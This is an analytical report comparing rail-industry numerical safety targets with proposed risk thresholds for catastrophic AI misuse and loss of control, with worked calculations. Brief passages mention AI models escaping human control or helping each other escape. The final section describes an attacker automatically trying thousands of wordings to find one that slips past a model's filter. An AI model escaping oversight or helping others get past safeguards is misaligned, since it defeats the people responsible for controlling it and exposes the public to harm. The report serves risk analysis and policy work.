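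Neither remedy in the table accounts for how many models are in use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. Adding a second such model could double the chance that at least one escapes. That chance is exactly 1.99% if the two fail independently. It would be lower if they shared a flaw and tended to fail together, and higher if they could help each other escape.

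A cap on the total risk from all companies would cover this, but somebody would have to estimate that total and divide the allowance among the companies. Without an agreed division, the first company to release a risky model could use up the whole allowance. Williams and colleagues worry that a gradual increase in the total may go unnoticed unless a regulator or similar body monitors it.

Alaga and Chen recommend more modest steps. They want developers to state which baseline they use, disclose more about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take developers almost no effort and would let outsiders see the drift, but it would not stop it. Preparing to reduce the total requires someone to decide what level of total risk is unacceptable.

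### The case for marginal risk

One argument for using marginal risk is that it is easier to measure. Nobody can observe the yearly rate of AI-assisted pandemics, but a researcher can give two groups of biology students the same planning task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Williams and colleagues accept this argument and consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but they criticize using competitors as the baseline.

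Still, such an experiment measures a difference in ability, not risk. If the model raises the students' average score by 10%, the chance of a successful attack might hardly change, or it might multiply if the extra help covers the one step where attackers used to fail. The size of the increase also means little without the starting level, since doubling a chance of one in a billion may be tolerable but doubling a chance of 1% is not.

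The other main argument is that strict safeguards at one company may achieve little if a similar model is available without them. A terrorist whom one company refuses would use the other model. OpenAI and Anthropic both reasoned this way. A company that spends heavily on safeguards may also lose customers to a less careful competitor without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues note, however, that none of the policies explicitly mentions this concern.

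Williams and colleagues reply that the first company's safeguards make no difference only under conditions that often do not hold. The terrorist must know that the competitor's model can help, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models instead of one. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. Accidents differ from misuse because a model that gives dangerous medical advice puts every additional user at risk, whatever other companies do.

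The company also has to know that its competitor's model is as capable and less well protected. Companies struggle to establish how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold that required them. A company could weaken its own protections for no good reason if it overestimates a competitor's model or misses some of that model's safeguards, and it has a commercial motive to make those mistakes.

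Even if the facts are right, the argument can excuse every company at once. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, and either model is enough for an attack. Each company can truthfully claim that removing its own model would not have prevented the attack. Meta's threshold had this problem because it applied only to a model without which the attack could not occur, and neither model would meet that condition. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Every mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

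Marginal risk relative to competitors is therefore more useful for guiding a company's own decisions than for judging whether a risk is acceptable. A company may reasonably ask whether an expensive safeguard will help anyone while a competitor's model remains available, but a regulator that can restrict both models has no reason to treat the competitor's behaviour as fixed.

### What years without a catastrophe show

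Developers may also want to cite a clean record. Suppose a company's models have been in wide use for four years without causing a catastrophe. The 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 3/4 = 0.75 catastrophes a year, so the record is compatible with one every 16 months. Buhl and colleagues' sample objective sets a limit of one in ten million per year, and the company would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe to support it.

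Even the weak bound assumes that the risk stayed the same for all four years. If the company replaced its model every six months and each version could do more than the last, only the current version's time in service is direct evidence of its risk. After six months, the upper bound for that version is six catastrophes a year.

Counting conversations instead of years does not solve this. A billion harmless requests for recipes and code provide almost no evidence about what happens when a skilled terrorist asks for help. The relevant number is how many capable people have seriously tried to misuse the model, and the developer may not know that number. If three have tried and failed, that is very weak evidence that a fourth would fail.

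The more a new model can do that its predecessors could not, the less their clean record can support its release. If earlier models could not plan a biological attack from start to finish, the absence of such attacks while they were in use may show only that they were not capable enough. The first model that can plan one starts with no record, just as decades of tram service gave little evidence about how the same type of wheel would perform at 200 km/h. A clean record is more useful when the new model is no more capable than the old one and has the same safeguards and similar users.

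## Numerical safety targets in rail

When a rail company estimates a risk explicitly, the criterion it has to meet can be a number. Engineers and regulators in Europe use several such numbers, which limit different things:

| Number | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design target | How often one function of a technical system may fail | One failure in a billion operating hours |
| MEM | How much a new system may add to one person's risk of death | One in 100,000 per year |
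| Societal risk limit | How often an accident may kill many people at once | 50 or more deaths at most once in 5,000 years |
| National reference value | Deaths and serious injuries on a country's whole railway | 120 per billion train-kilometres in the United Kingdom |

A system can meet one of these limits and fail another, so it matters which one a safety case uses.

### Two targets for technical systems

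The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), which amended Regulation 402/2013, sets two design targets. The stricter one applies if a failure could credibly lead directly to a catastrophic accident, meaning one with multiple deaths. The company does not have to reduce this risk further once it has shown that the function fails at most once in a billion operating hours (10^-9 per hour). For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people, the limit is one failure in 10 million hours (10^-7 per hour).

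*Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) suggests choosing between the two targets by how many people an accident would put at risk, because nobody can know in advance how many it will kill. The weaker target applies when a "very small number" of people are at risk, typically no more than five. If a whole train loses its brakes, everyone on board is at risk, so the stricter target applies. If one door opens while the train is moving, only the people near it are at risk, so the weaker target is enough.

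The company has to classify a derailment by the harm it could plausibly cause, even though the actual harm is often less. It can ignore far-fetched worst cases. It can also use the weaker target when many people are exposed but multiple deaths are not credible, for example because the trains run slowly. In that case, it must record its reasons, and an independent assessor must check them.

### Direct failures and outside barriers

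A failure leads "directly" to an accident if it can cause the accident without any further failure. Many railway failures would cause an accident only if something else went wrong too. The European Commission uses the term "barrier" for a safeguard outside the system that makes the hazard rarer or limits the harm. A barrier can be a technical device, an operating procedure or an organisational measure.

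A company may use a weaker target for a system if it can show that barriers keep the overall level of safety the same. Suppose a signalling computer wrongly sends a train towards an occupied section of track once in 10 million hours, and a separate device stops the train in 99 out of 100 such cases. The two together fail once in a billion hours:

10^-7 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per hour

The computer therefore needs to meet only the weaker target, even though the accident would be catastrophic. The computer and the device together must still meet the stricter target.

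This calculation works only if the device is always present. If half the lines lack it and trains spend half their time on them, the average rate is about 5 × 10^-8, or 50 times the target. Jovicic therefore expects the railway to reach the required level of safety even when a barrier is absent. The barrier must also be independent of the system it protects, and someone must be responsible for monitoring whether it works as well as the company assumed. A driver's reaction counts if it is part of a documented procedure, but a passenger's does not, even if the passenger would probably notice the danger and pull the emergency handle.

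### Where the targets do not apply

The European Commission intended the targets for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. A company may not use them to design purely mechanical parts, such as axles, so the steel tyre that broke at Eschede would have been outside their scope. If a system has both mechanical and electronic parts, the company has to analyse the hazards of the mechanical parts separately. For mechanical hazards, Jovicic prefers codes of practice or reference systems.

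The targets also do not apply to changes in operations or organisation, or to failures that can injure but not kill. The company's own procedures, not the targets, cover errors by drivers and maintenance staff. Most importantly, the European Commission forbids using the targets as overall limits for a country's railway.

Because of this last restriction, the European Commission renamed these targets in 2015. The 2009 and 2013 versions of the regulation contained only one, called a risk acceptance criterion. When the Commission added a second, it called both "harmonised design targets" to distinguish accepting the risks of technical systems from accepting operational risks or the railway's overall risk.

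The target of "one in a billion per hour" specifies only how reliable one function has to be, but the old name could have led someone to read it as the amount of danger that Europeans accept from railways. According to Jovicic, railways are too complex and varied for anyone to define a single criterion that covers everything affecting their safety.

Jovicic writes that the targets correspond to the existing level of railway safety and are similar to the levels in civil aviation. They were not derived from a judgement about how many deaths are acceptable. The European Commission delayed the new targets partly to check that they would at least maintain the existing level of railway safety. A country may demand a stricter target, through a notified national rule, if it needs one to maintain its railway's current safety. A company may use a weaker target for a specific hazard if it can show that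 this would maintain the country's existing safety. So even a rail company that estimates its risk explicitly relies on a comparison with past safety.

The uniform figure mainly helps manufacturers. It is the strictest target that a country can require for mutual recognition, so a manufacturer that meets it in one country does not normally have to meet a different one in another.

### One failure in a billion hours

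A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates 5 million operating hours a year. A function that fails once in a billion hours would fail about once in 200 years across the fleet. Over a 30-year service life, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−30/200), or about 14%.

But each function has its own target. If the trains have 20 functions whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, and each function only just meets its target, the fleet will have such a failure about once every 10 years. The chance of at least one in 30 years rises to 95%. Not every such failure would cause an accident, but a fleet can still be much more dangerous than "one in a billion" suggests.

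Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, since the 3/T rule would require about three billion hours without a failure.

Engineers instead calculate the rate from parts that fail often enough to measure. Suppose a brake controller has two channels, either of which can stop the train. Each channel fails at a rate of λ = 10^-5 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and the controller detects a failed channel within τ = 5 hours and stops the train safely. Both channels must fail within that time for the brakes to be lost:

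1. One of the two channels fails first, at a rate of 2λ = 2 × 10^-5 per hour.
2. The probability that the other fails before anyone detects the first failure is about λτ = 5 × 10^-5.
3. The controller therefore loses both channels at a rate of 2λ × λτ = 10^-9 per hour.

The company needs only about 300,000 failure-free hours to support the rate for one channel, and 60 trains with one such channel each could provide them in a year. The rest of the case depends on reasoning, which can fail if an assumption is wrong. For example, if a failed channel goes unnoticed for 300 hours instead of five, the overall rate rises to 6 × 10^-8, which is 60 times the target.

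Failures with a shared cause are worse, because detecting a single failure quickly doesn't prevent them. If 1% of the failures in one channel also disable the other, perhaps because both use the same power supply, the controller loses both at a rate of about 10^-7 per hour, which is 100 times the target. Jovicic requires engineers to look for such common causes and to take account of how long a hidden failure can last. But to prove by testing that shared failures are rarer than one in a billion hours, the company would again need three billion hours of testing, so at some point it has to rely on an engineer's argument that the two channels have nothing important in common.

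### Failures that the number does not include

The calculation covers random hardware failures but not systematic ones, such as those caused by software faults. Suppose a programming error disables a train's brakes whenever two sensors send a rare combination of readings, and this happens about once a year on each train. A fleet of 1,000 trains would then have about 1,000 brake failures a year, while the calculated hardware failure rate would still be one per billion hours.

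Meeting the numerical target is therefore only one of three conditions for accepting the risk. The company must also control systematic faults through safety and quality processes that are as demanding as the target. Finally, it must record the conditions for using the system safely and pass them to whoever is responsible for integrating the system into the railway.

The railway standards link each target to a safety integrity level. Level 4 corresponds to one failure in a billion hours and level 2 to one in 10 million. For software, the level reflects only the methods that engineers used to develop it, although the figures can give the impression that someone has measured how often level 4 software fails.

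Jovicic calls the targets "semi-quantitative" for this reason, and adds that they are requirements for the design, which may differ from the system's performance in service. The number is still useful because it forces engineers to find single points of failure and stops a company from claiming a very low rate for a system with only one channel. It is much weaker evidence about a system whose main dangers come from its specification or software.

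### A limit for each person

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the risk to a person rather than the failure rate of a machine. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment 4. Risk acceptance criteria* defines endogenous mortality as deaths from "technological facts", including work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself projects, entertainment and sport. The name instead suggests deaths from natural causes, and people sometimes describe the rule that way.

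In developed countries, this death rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15. The rule sets it at 2 in 10,000 per person per year and requires that a new transport system not raise it significantly. The maximum increase is 1 in 100,000 per person per year:

10^-5 ÷ (2 × 10^-4) = 0.05, or 5%

A new system may therefore add at most 5% to the lowest death rate of any age group. Basing the limit on the safest age group makes the rule strict, because 5% of an older group's higher rate would allow more deaths.

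The MEM limit applies to all of a system's hazards together, so it can be used to check the design targets. Consider a passenger who spends 500 hours a year on trains, and assume that each catastrophic failure kills everyone on board. One function that fails once in a billion hours adds a risk of 500 × 10^-9, or 1 in 2 million per year. Twenty such functions would reach the MEM limit, even without counting collisions caused by drivers or broken rails. A crew member who spends 1,500 hours a year on board would then face three times the limit. The assumption that everyone dies is pessimistic, but the example shows that a system can meet every design target and still fail MEM.

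MEM has the advantage of not needing a similar existing system for comparison. Its weaknesses come from its two numbers, the baseline and the 5%. If technology has become safer since the baseline was set, the limit should fall too. With a baseline of 1 in 10,000, for instance, the same 5% would allow only 1 in 200,000.

The 5% share also applies to each system separately. Twenty new systems that each used their full allowance would double the baseline risk for a person exposed to all of them. The limit requires a definition of a system, because without one a city that opened a metro and a tram network could claim either one allowance or two.

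### Stricter limits for many deaths

Global Railway Review, a trade journal, describes MEM as a limit on risk to the individual, so MEM does not by itself limit how many people one accident can kill. A railway with a million regular passengers could meet it even if a single accident killed 50 of them every five years.

British regulators have a separate limit for large accidents. According to Haugen and Rausand, the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. For the railway above, this limit would be 1,000 times stricter than one accident every five years.

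Engineers often show such limits on an FN-curve, which plots the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of deaths (N), as Hatch's *Risk acceptance criteria for railway* (2022) explains. The British figure gives one point on the graph. To set limits for accidents with other numbers of deaths, a regulator must decide how quickly the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. The table compares two possible rules that pass through that point.

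| Deaths in one accident | Frequency falls in proportion to deaths | Frequency falls with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Once in 500 years | Once in 50 years |
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |

Under the first rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Under the second, it must be 100 times as rare, because the regulator treats one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total deaths. Haugen and Rausand list this aversion to catastrophes among the factors that influence which risks people accept. Accident data cannot determine which rule is right, because the choice depends on how much worse people consider one large accident than many small ones.

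The European design targets are a much cruder version of the same idea. A function whose failure could kill one person may fail 100 times as often as one whose failure could kill 100, so the average number of deaths per hour is the same at both limits. But there are only two targets. An accident that would kill five people typically falls under the weaker one, while an accident that could kill ten has to be 100 times as rare. The stricter target is the same whether a crash could kill ten people or 400. This is tolerable for trains because the number of people on board limits how many can die in most accidents.

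### Reference values for whole railways

The EU also has numerical limits for entire national railways, called national reference values. Each is based on the country's past casualty rate, which is the number of deaths plus one-tenth of the number of serious injuries, divided by the distance trains have run. The method dates from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009). The current values are in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2012* (2012), which covers passengers, employees, level crossing users, trespassers, other people and society as a whole. The table shows some of these values per billion train-kilometres. The passenger figures count only the distance run by passenger trains.

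| Country | Passengers | Level crossing users | Trespassers | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.73 | 23.5 | 84.5 | 120 |
| Germany | 8.13 | 67.8 | 113 | 203 |
| Romania | 170 | 341 | 829 | 1,240 |
| Lithuania | 97.2 | 522 | 2,050 | 2,590 |

Level crossing users and trespassers make up about nine-tenths of the rail deaths counted in the United Kingdom and Germany. More reliable brakes or door controllers would prevent few of those deaths, so a country could meet every design target and hardly change its total.

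The reference values also differ in being based on recorded accidents. According to Eurostat, 750 people died in EU railway accidents in 2024, down from 841 in 2023. Those numbers are large enough to measure a casualty rate directly, whereas engineers can only calculate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. But because the reference values concern past accidents, they are of no use for approving a new train.

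Countries must also meet a common safety target, which is either the highest national reference value or ten times the European average, whichever is lower. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST* (2022) found that no country's value was above ten times the average. The common target therefore equals the worst country's past record in every category and gives countries with poor records no incentive to catch up. A multiplier of five would have made the target stricter than the reference values of one to five countries, depending on the category.

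### How a country passes or fails

The annual assessment has four steps, which Northern Ireland's rail regulator describes in the Rail Safety Authority's *Common Safety Indicators* (2024):

1. The assessor compares the latest year and a weighted five-year average with the reference value. The country passes if either is low enough.
2. If both are too high, the assessor allows the average to exceed the reference value by 20%. If it is still too high, the assessor may leave out the worst accident, provided that it was more severe than any accident in the data behind the reference value.
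3. If the country still fails, the assessor checks whether this is the first such failure in three years.
4. The assessor also checks whether the number of significant accidents per train-kilometre has risen by more than chance would explain.

The last two steps determine whether the assessor reports acceptable safety, a possible deterioration or a probable one.

So many steps are necessary because a single death can push a small railway far above its reference value. In 2022 one person in the "others" category died on Northern Ireland's railway, which produced a rate of 163 per billion train-kilometres, compared with a reference value of 7. The figures imply that trains ran about 6 million kilometres that year, so the reference value would allow one such death roughly every 23 years. The five-year average was also too high, and the category passed only after the Rail Safety Authority left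 out the worst accident. The authority concluded that safety was acceptable in all six categories, which is reasonable, since one death is weak evidence of whether a railway is becoming more dangerous.

The more serious problem is that the reference values are old. They use data from 2004 to 2009, and the European Commission last updated them in 2012. Railways have become much safer since then, so a country's rail safety can get considerably worse and still be better than its reference values.

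The European Union Agency for Railways repeated the first two steps of its 2020 assessment with hypothetical reference values from 2013 to 2017 to see how much newer values would change the results. Countries failed 31 times against the newer values and 11 times against the old ones, with only three failures in common. For passengers, no country failed against the old values, but seven did against the newer ones. Some of the failures against the old values may reflect better record-keeping, because countries now count trespassers and "others" more accurately.

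The follow-up has been weak too. A country with a possible deterioration must explain it to the European Commission, and one with a probable deterioration must also, where appropriate, submit a plan to improve safety. There are no further sanctions. From 2014 to 2019, countries should have sent 31 reports, but the agency could find only 17. The agency still considers the assessment worth keeping, because in most countries it is the only source of numerical targets for railway safety.

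The European Union Agency for Railways still used the old values in its *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025), which covered accidents from 2019 to 2023. A note published with the 2026 report of the same title acknowledges outdated reference values as a known weakness.

New data would help the assessment detect gradual changes in common accidents, but not judge the risk of a rare disaster. Most five-year periods contain no such disaster, and a country that had one could still pass because the assessor may leave out an accident worse than any in the reference data. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring a trend, since one crash can distort an average for years, but it makes a good result very weak evidence that a catastrophic accident is unlikely.

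## Numerical targets for catastrophic AI risk

The rail targets limit how often something fails or how many people die, whereas AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do. For example, a developer may promise stronger safeguards once a model can help a biology graduate make a known virus. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of a given harm, for example by capping the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at one in 10,000 per year.

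Capability is only part of the risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One offers its model to 200 vetted laboratories, and the other publishes the weights. Both models have crossed the same capability threshold, but the published one is much easier to misuse.

### Arguments for each kind of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared the two approaches when three companies had published capability thresholds and none seemed to have a clear limit on risk. They considered risk thresholds better in principle:

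- A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a company is less likely to guard against a harmless ability and miss a dangerous one.
- Different threats can share a unit, such as expected deaths. Without one, a company may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.
- A company that commits to a limit in advance cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
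- The company can choose how to meet the limit, so regulators need not prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers don't know much about why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily bias the overall estimate.

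Deciding how much risk is acceptable also involves judgements about the value of a life and the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Copying a figure from another industry would not settle the matter, because these figures vary widely. In a survey they cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion.

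A capability threshold is easier to apply than a risk threshold because the company can test the model directly. But a test can show only that harm is possible, not how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A company would first set a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major epidemic. It estimates that a model would reach this limit by enabling an extra 2% of biology graduates to make a dangerous virus. To leave a margin, the company might require stronger safeguards if tests show that the model enables an extra 1%. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the choice of this threshold but not determine it, and to be given more weight as they improve.

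The limit also depends on which harms it covers. American regulators once had separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each 30 in a million, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Similarly, a limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than a limit for everything an AI model might cause.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

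Since 2025 researchers have tried to supply the missing estimates. Many start from a simple formula, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply to each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of one type each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million.

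*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) develops this approach into six steps. Researchers choose representative scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, and estimate the harm without AI. They then choose indicators of a model's abilities, such as test scores, and ask experts how much each score would change the estimates. Finally, they combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from the range that experts consider plausible and calculates the harm. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

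In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, each a different kind of cyberattack. They calculated that the AI models of the time increased the expected damage in seven of them. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, and a language model simulating several experts made estimates for all nine scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

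Anterola and colleagues wanted the same minimum threshold for all companies. Their cyber threshold applies once a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model had done so before 2026. Of two models released that April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. To show why the threshold matters, Anterola and colleagues calculated that a company would have to cut such a model's exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of the level with public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They chose the inputs as illustrations and would keep the threshold where it is even if the dollar figures changed.

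Other researchers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes basing cyber thresholds on them. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on the state of the art in risk modeling, even though the EU AI Code requires developers to use it. They explain that classical methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is a poor fit for a general-purpose model.

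### From a laboratory test to expected deaths

In the most useful worked example, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI helped individuals or very small groups to engineer a virus. The hypothetical scenario assumes no new safeguards. In it, a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel finds that AI can also help produce satisfactory attack plans.

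The model has six inputs:

- the number of people in each of three groups: biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else who is relevant;
- the share of each group who could make the virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would still stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
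- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated these from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The table gives the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer the virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
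| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are graduates without a doctorate in biology, whom Righetti considers less likely to try. The estimate is that about one in 17 million of them would try each year, a rate nobody can measure. If twice as many people in every group tried, the expected deaths would double.

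The central figures are medians, so half of the simulations gave a higher number. The mean matters more for a limit on expected deaths, because a few very bad outcomes account for much of the total. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common when uncertain quantities are multiplied, the mean with AI help would be over 50,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. Two analysts using the same simulation could disagree about whether a model passes if one compares the limit with the median and the other with the mean.

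Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The new estimate is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read the same report, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be. Anterola and colleagues considered the biological evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

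Whether the estimate is good enough depends on the limit. Under Buhl and colleagues' sample objective, an AI system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in 10 million per year. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, 90,000 times that limit. At the low end of both ranges, the increase is 0.13 points, still 13,000 times the limit. A very uncertain estimate can therefore be enough to reject a model, but accepting a model would require an estimate whose whole plausible range is below the limit.

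### One failure in a billion hours

The stricter rail target allows a function to fail once in a billion operating hours. A popular AI model may run as many copies, or instances, at once. If a million of them run all year, they accumulate 8.76 billion hours:

1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × 10^-9 failures per hour = 8.76 failures per year

If each failure could cause a catastrophe, the rail target would allow about nine potential catastrophes a year across the fleet. Limiting the whole fleet's risk of catastrophe to one in 10 million per year would require a failure rate of about 10^-17 per hour, nearly 90 million times stricter than the rail target.

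The difference arises because rail engineers limit failures per hour of operation, and the AI fleet runs far more hours. The 1,000 trains in the earlier example run 5 million hours a year, and the AI fleet runs about 1,750 times as many. A catastrophic risk to society is easier to limit per year, for all copies together, because the public is exposed to the whole fleet.

Hours are also an awkward measure of how much an AI model does. If faster chips let a model complete twice as many tasks per hour and its failure rate per task stays the same, then its failure rate per hour doubles. A limit per task would avoid this problem, but then a developer could double the total risk by doubling the number of tasks.

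The average also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Nine separate failures a year give about the same average as one event every 114,000 years in which all million copies fail together. Engineers can study separate failures and correct the cause, but they may not get that chance if all the copies fail at once. Identical software makes simultaneous failure more plausible than it is for a fleet of trains with separate brakes.

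### An event that kills everyone

Under MEM, a new system may add at most one in 100,000 per year to each person's risk of death. For an event that would kill everyone, this limit allows a one in 100,000 chance of extinction each year, or about 0.1% over a century. With eight billion people, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year. A limit on individual risk does not distinguish this chance of extinction from 80,000 separate deaths a year, which humanity would survive.

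A societal limit takes account of how many people die together, but the result depends heavily on how regulators extend it. The British limit for an accident with 50 or more deaths is once in 5,000 years. Extending it to eight billion deaths, far beyond anything its authors intended, gives these results:

| Rule | Highest allowed chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
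|---|---|---|
| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| British limit, falling in proportion to deaths | About 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| British limit, falling with the square of deaths | About 1 in 10^20 | Less than one in a billion |

The strictest and weakest limits differ by a factor of about 10^15. All three rules look reasonable for trains, where they produce figures that engineers can discuss, but for extinction the choice of rule matters far more than any evidence about a particular model.

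### Doubt about the argument itself

A very low calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about attempts to show that particle accelerators could not destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion per year, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the risk might be one in a thousand. The total is then:

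0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5

The total risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, but halving the chance of a serious flaw would halve the total. To support a total of one in a billion, the developer would need to show that the chance of a serious flaw is below one in a million.

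A 1% chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate for a long argument. Murray and colleagues note that a confident top claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 82%.

A second argument can help in the same way as a second brake channel. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, there is a one in 10,000 chance that both are, and the total risk falls to about one in 10 million. But arguments about the same model often share assumptions. A developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities and, separately, that its safeguards would stop any misuse. If the test team failed to bring out the model's full abilities, both arguments may be flawed.

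Rail calculations can also be flawed, but a train operator usually has a chance to discover the error. If a brake channel fails once in 100,000 hours, far more often than its designer calculated, a fleet of 1,000 trains will have about one failure a week, and the second channel will stop the train. An AI developer may get no warning like this about a flaw that matters only in a catastrophe.

### When experts disagree by a factor of 100

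Rail law requires explicit risk estimates to be robust, meaning that small changes in the assumptions must not significantly change the safety requirements. AI estimates are far from meeting this condition, as Righetti's ranges show. Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, and safeguards reduce the added risk in proportion to the share of dangerous help they block.

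| Estimate used | Risk added by AI, in percentage points per year | Share that safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of both ranges | 0.13 | None |
| Central estimates | 0.90 | 78% |
| High end of both ranges | 11.35 | 98% |

The company would need no new safeguards in the first case and nearly perfect ones in the last. These are large changes in the assumptions, but Righetti considers them all plausible. Even a change too small to detect in crime statistics would affect the safeguards required. If one graduate in eight million would try an attack instead of one in 17 million, and the other groups changed in proportion, the safeguards would have to block 89%.

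Estimates from different groups can still have similar medians. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities. This fivefold rise matches the low end of the fivefold to sevenfold rise in Righetti's study, although the survey covered more kinds of epidemic. Similar medians are useful for setting priorities, but they do not narrow the range of estimates.

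People disagree even about the rough size of the risk from loss of control. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, consider disaster the most likely outcome if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with today's understanding. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group, companies that develop AI at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe, which falls to about 40% if the government caps each company's assessed risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses these figures and also tests a lower pair, 25% and 10%, treating all four as scenario inputs rather than estimates.

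Moving from 75% to 25% is a large change in the assumptions, but both figures are far above any limit used in rail, so under the robustness rule the requirement not to proceed on those terms stays the same. The rule is a bigger obstacle for people who think the risk is low, because they have to show that it would remain low under assumptions their critics find reasonable.

### Systematic failures and deliberate misuse

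The rail target covers only random hardware failures, so even a precise failure rate would leave out most of what worries AI researchers. Most AI model failures are systematic, because a model does not wear out and its failures usually come from something it learned in training.

A model's answers vary at random, so a developer can ask it the same dangerous question 10,000 times and count how often it helps. But the result applies only to that question and others like it. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 wordings of a dangerous request. An attacker who uses software to try 50,000 wordings has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works, if the results are independent. The attacker can then reuse and share that wording until the developer fixes the problem.

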